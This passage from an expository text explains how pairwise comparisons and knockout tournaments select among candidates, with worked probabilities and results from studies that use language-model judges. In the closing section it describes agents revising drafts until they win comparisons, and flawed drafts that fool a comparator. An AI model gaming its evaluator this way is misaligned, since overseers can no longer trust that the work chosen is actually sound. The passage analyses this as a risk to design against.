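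A random order takes this control away from her but leaves the result to chance. A balanced bracket reduces the problem by requiring the winner to beat several opponents. Rules that use every comparison avoid it completely but need more comparisons.

Order can also matter when preferences contain no cycle, if the agent runs out of time. Dutta's (2020) *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice* models someone who makes the easy comparisons first and, when she has to stop, picks at random from the options she hasn't yet rejected. In the paper's example, she prefers a to b and b to c. Offered only b and c, she often fails to finish the comparison, and she picks c one time in three. When a is also available, she always rejects b quickly but compares a with c only one time in five. The rest of the time she picks at random between a and c, so she picks c two times in five overall. Adding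 the best option therefore makes the worst one more likely to be chosen.

### Where to spend repeated comparisons

The brackets above use the comparator's usual verdicts. If the agent runs the comparator only once per match, B wins the first bracket about 34% of the time, A 30%, D 23% and C 14%, so the plan that wins on the usual verdicts isn't the most likely winner.

Taking the majority verdict of several independent runs reduces this randomness, but close pairs need many more runs. The comparator picks B over D with probability 0.80, so seven runs are enough for the majority to favour B at least 95% of the time. It picks C over D with probability 0.55, and reaching the same reliability takes about 270 runs. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin over 0.5, so halving the margin requires about four times as many.

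An agent that gives every pair the same number of runs therefore wastes most of them. Research on dueling bandits looks at how to allocate runs better. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one option and observes its payoff. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine might show a user results from two ranking methods and record which method's results the user clicks. The learner must balance trying uncertain pairs against using the options that already look good.

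The learner also needs a definition of the best option. According to Dickey and Terzoglou, researchers first assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Later researchers looked for the Copeland winner, the von Neumann winner (the maximal lottery of the previous section) or the winners under other tournament rules. The four plans have no Condorcet winner for a learner to find, but every menu has Copeland and von Neumann winners.

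The target determines which comparisons need more runs. C against D is the hardest pair to settle, and its result matters for the Copeland rule because D would join A and B as a winner if it beat C. The result doesn't affect the maximal lottery, since the lottery over A, B and D already does well enough against C to remain maximal whatever happens between C and D. A designer who wants the lottery can therefore skip those 270 runs.

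### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a comparison shows which candidate the comparator usually picks, but that choice may be wrong. A language model that prefers confident answers, or has learned a false fact, can make the same mistake on every run. If it picks the worse of two answers in 60% of runs, the majority of 25 runs is wrong about 85% of the time, so repetition makes the error more likely.

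*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. Guan and Du had a language model write eight answers to each problem and selected one by a balanced knockout. Five verifiers, all copies of a weaker model with different instructions, decided each match by vote. One compared the answers on logical soundness and another on domain knowledge. Each verifier saw the pair in both orders. They also ran the knockout with a single general question, "which solution is better?", asked either once or five times.

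The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the answers and GPT-5 mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, HLE is a set of multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

| Method of selection | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
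| Highest score from a reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| Most approvals, each answer judged alone on the same aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, general question asked once | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 59.3 |
| Knockout, general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

Asking the general question five times instead of once added between 0.7 and 3.2 points. Asking about five different aspects instead of repeating the general question added another 4 to 13 points with about the same amount of computation. We would expect this if many of the judge's errors persisted across repetitions but differed between aspects.

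When both methods used the same aspects, comparing two answers beat approving or rejecting each one separately by 2 to 8 points, although the difference on HMMT could be due to chance. But approving answers aspect by aspect beat comparing them with a general question on every task in the table, so breaking the judgement into aspects seems to have mattered at least as much as making it pairwise. The approvals were only yes or no, and a finer rating scale might have narrowed the gap between rating and comparing. The knockout can also use about four times as much input text as separate approval.

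Across three models and five tasks, the aspect-wise knockout had the best score in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on the chess task, where the most common answer was right 99.0% of the time and the knockout's choice was right 98.7% of the time. The gains were small wherever the model already solved nearly every problem.

### What a knockout loses

For the chess task, Guan and Du also made all 28 comparisons among GPT-5.2's eight answers. Choosing the answer with the most wins solved 75.7% of the problems, compared with 70.0% for the knockout's seven comparisons. A single answer, with no selection, was right 57.3% of the time, and no selection method could exceed 80%, because none of the eight answers was correct on the other problems. The knockout therefore achieved 56% of the possible improvement and the full set of comparisons 81%, although Guan and Du conclude that the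 knockout captures most of the available signal.

A persistent error hurts a good candidate more in a knockout than in a full comparison. If the judge wrongly prefers one rival to it, the candidate loses one win out of seven in a full comparison but is out of the knockout as soon as the two meet. On the chess task, the vote favoured the correct answer in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If errors were independent, a single correct answer would win the three matches in a row it needs only 68% of the time. If candidates entered one at a time and it came first, it would need seven wins, which it would get about 41% of the time. Guan and Du conclude from the 87.9% figure that the bracket hardly matters, which is reasonable when several answers are correct but less so when only one is.

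Across five random brackets for each problem, the overall scores varied by only a few points, ranging from 68.7% to 71.3% on the chess task. The winning answers may have varied more, because the score stays the same when one correct answer replaces another or when gains on some problems offset losses on others. Guan and Du report that each verifier's preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples, so cycles were probably a smaller problem here than plain mistakes.

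Letting each candidate lose twice before it drops out raised the chess score to 72.3% with about 14 comparisons. This is a sensible compromise when comparing every pair would take too many comparisons. However, it did slightly worse than the ordinary knockout with the same model on another chess task, choosing the best move.

Users can also change what "better" means through the aspects, without training anything. Guan and Du added a verifier that preferred concise solutions and gave it three votes. The chosen solutions on AIME became 13% to 16% shorter, and the number of correct answers did not fall by more than three in any setting on the two mathematics competitions.

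### Selecting from thousands of candidates

Comparing every pair is impractical when there are very many candidates. *From What to Why* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents ChemMAS, which recommends a catalyst, a solvent and a reagent for a chemical reaction. It collects up to 5,000 combinations from records of similar reactions and pairs them at random. Four language-model agents discuss each pair and vote. One considers the combination as a whole, and the other three each specialize in the catalyst, the solvent or the reagent. The system shuffles the winners and pairs them again until 50 combinations remain.

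Narrowing 5,000 combinations to 50 takes 4,950 matches, because each match removes one. Comparing all pairs would take about 12.5 million matches. If each round halves the field, the seventh round starts with 79 combinations and would end with 40, so it has to stop after 29 matches to leave 50.

Even if the agents never make a mistake, the 50 survivors are not the 50 best, because two excellent combinations can meet in the first round and one of them must be eliminated. With random pairing and no mistakes, only about 30 of the true top 50 would survive, always including the best one. That is acceptable if a chemist needs a few good options, but not if she needs a complete list.

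Yang and colleagues chose a knockout because they consider absolute scores hard to calibrate across very different combinations. They report that the system's first recommendation was 20% to 35% closer to the recorded conditions than that of specialized chemistry models, and 10% to 15% closer than that of general language models. These figures are for the whole system, which also uses a chemical database and specially trained agents, so they don't show how much the knockout contributed.

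Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025 to propose research hypotheses, ranks them in an Elo tournament with simulated debates as the matches. Losing hypotheses stay in the tournament, and new ones can join at any time. But the ratings depend on the judge, so if the top rating rises as the system revises its hypotheses, they may be better science or only more persuasive in debates.

### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

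A longer list of candidates is more likely to include an excellent one, but it is also more likely to include one that the comparator badly misjudges, such as a program that looks elegant but deletes the wrong files.

Suppose 1% of an agent's drafts are flawed in a way that makes the comparator prefer them to every sound draft. A menu of 100 drafts contains at least one such draft with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If it does, a flawed draft always wins a knockout, because it can lose only to another flawed draft. A flawed draft also wins under every rule that picks from the top cycle, including the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries. The Borda rule might still choose a sound draft if the flawed one wins all its comparisons narrowly, but not if it wins them easily.

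To see how the two effects combine, suppose 10% of drafts are excellent, 1% are flawed in this way and the rest are mediocre. The comparator makes no other mistakes. The agent then picks an excellent draft if the menu has at least one of those and no flawed one, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.89ⁿ:

| Drafts on the menu | Chance of choosing an excellent one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 23 | 73% |
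| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |

With these numbers the best menu has 23 drafts, and an agent that writes 100 does worse than one that writes eight.

Guan and Du cite research that found a similar limit in practice, where incorrect answers that a verifier accepts cap what repeated sampling can achieve. In their own tests, accuracy generally rose up to 16 candidates, the largest number they tried. This doesn't rule out a decline with more candidates, because if 1% of answers were flawed in this way, a set of 16 would contain one only about 15% of the time.

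Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that a knockout's chance of failure can shrink towards zero as the agent uses more computation. Their result assumes that the model sometimes produces a correct answer and that the comparator does better than chance. If the comparator reliably prefers a flawed draft to correct ones, the second assumption fails, and running the same comparator more times can't fix that.

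The share of flawed drafts may also grow if an agent revises its drafts until they win comparisons, because it will keep any change that helps a draft win, whether or not the change improves the plan. A designer can limit this by keeping the menu short, or by removing flawed drafts with a test that doesn't share the comparator's weaknesses, such as running a program on a copy of the files. If the test caught nine in ten of the flawed drafts before the tournament, a menu of 100 would contain at least one about 10% of the time instead of 63%.
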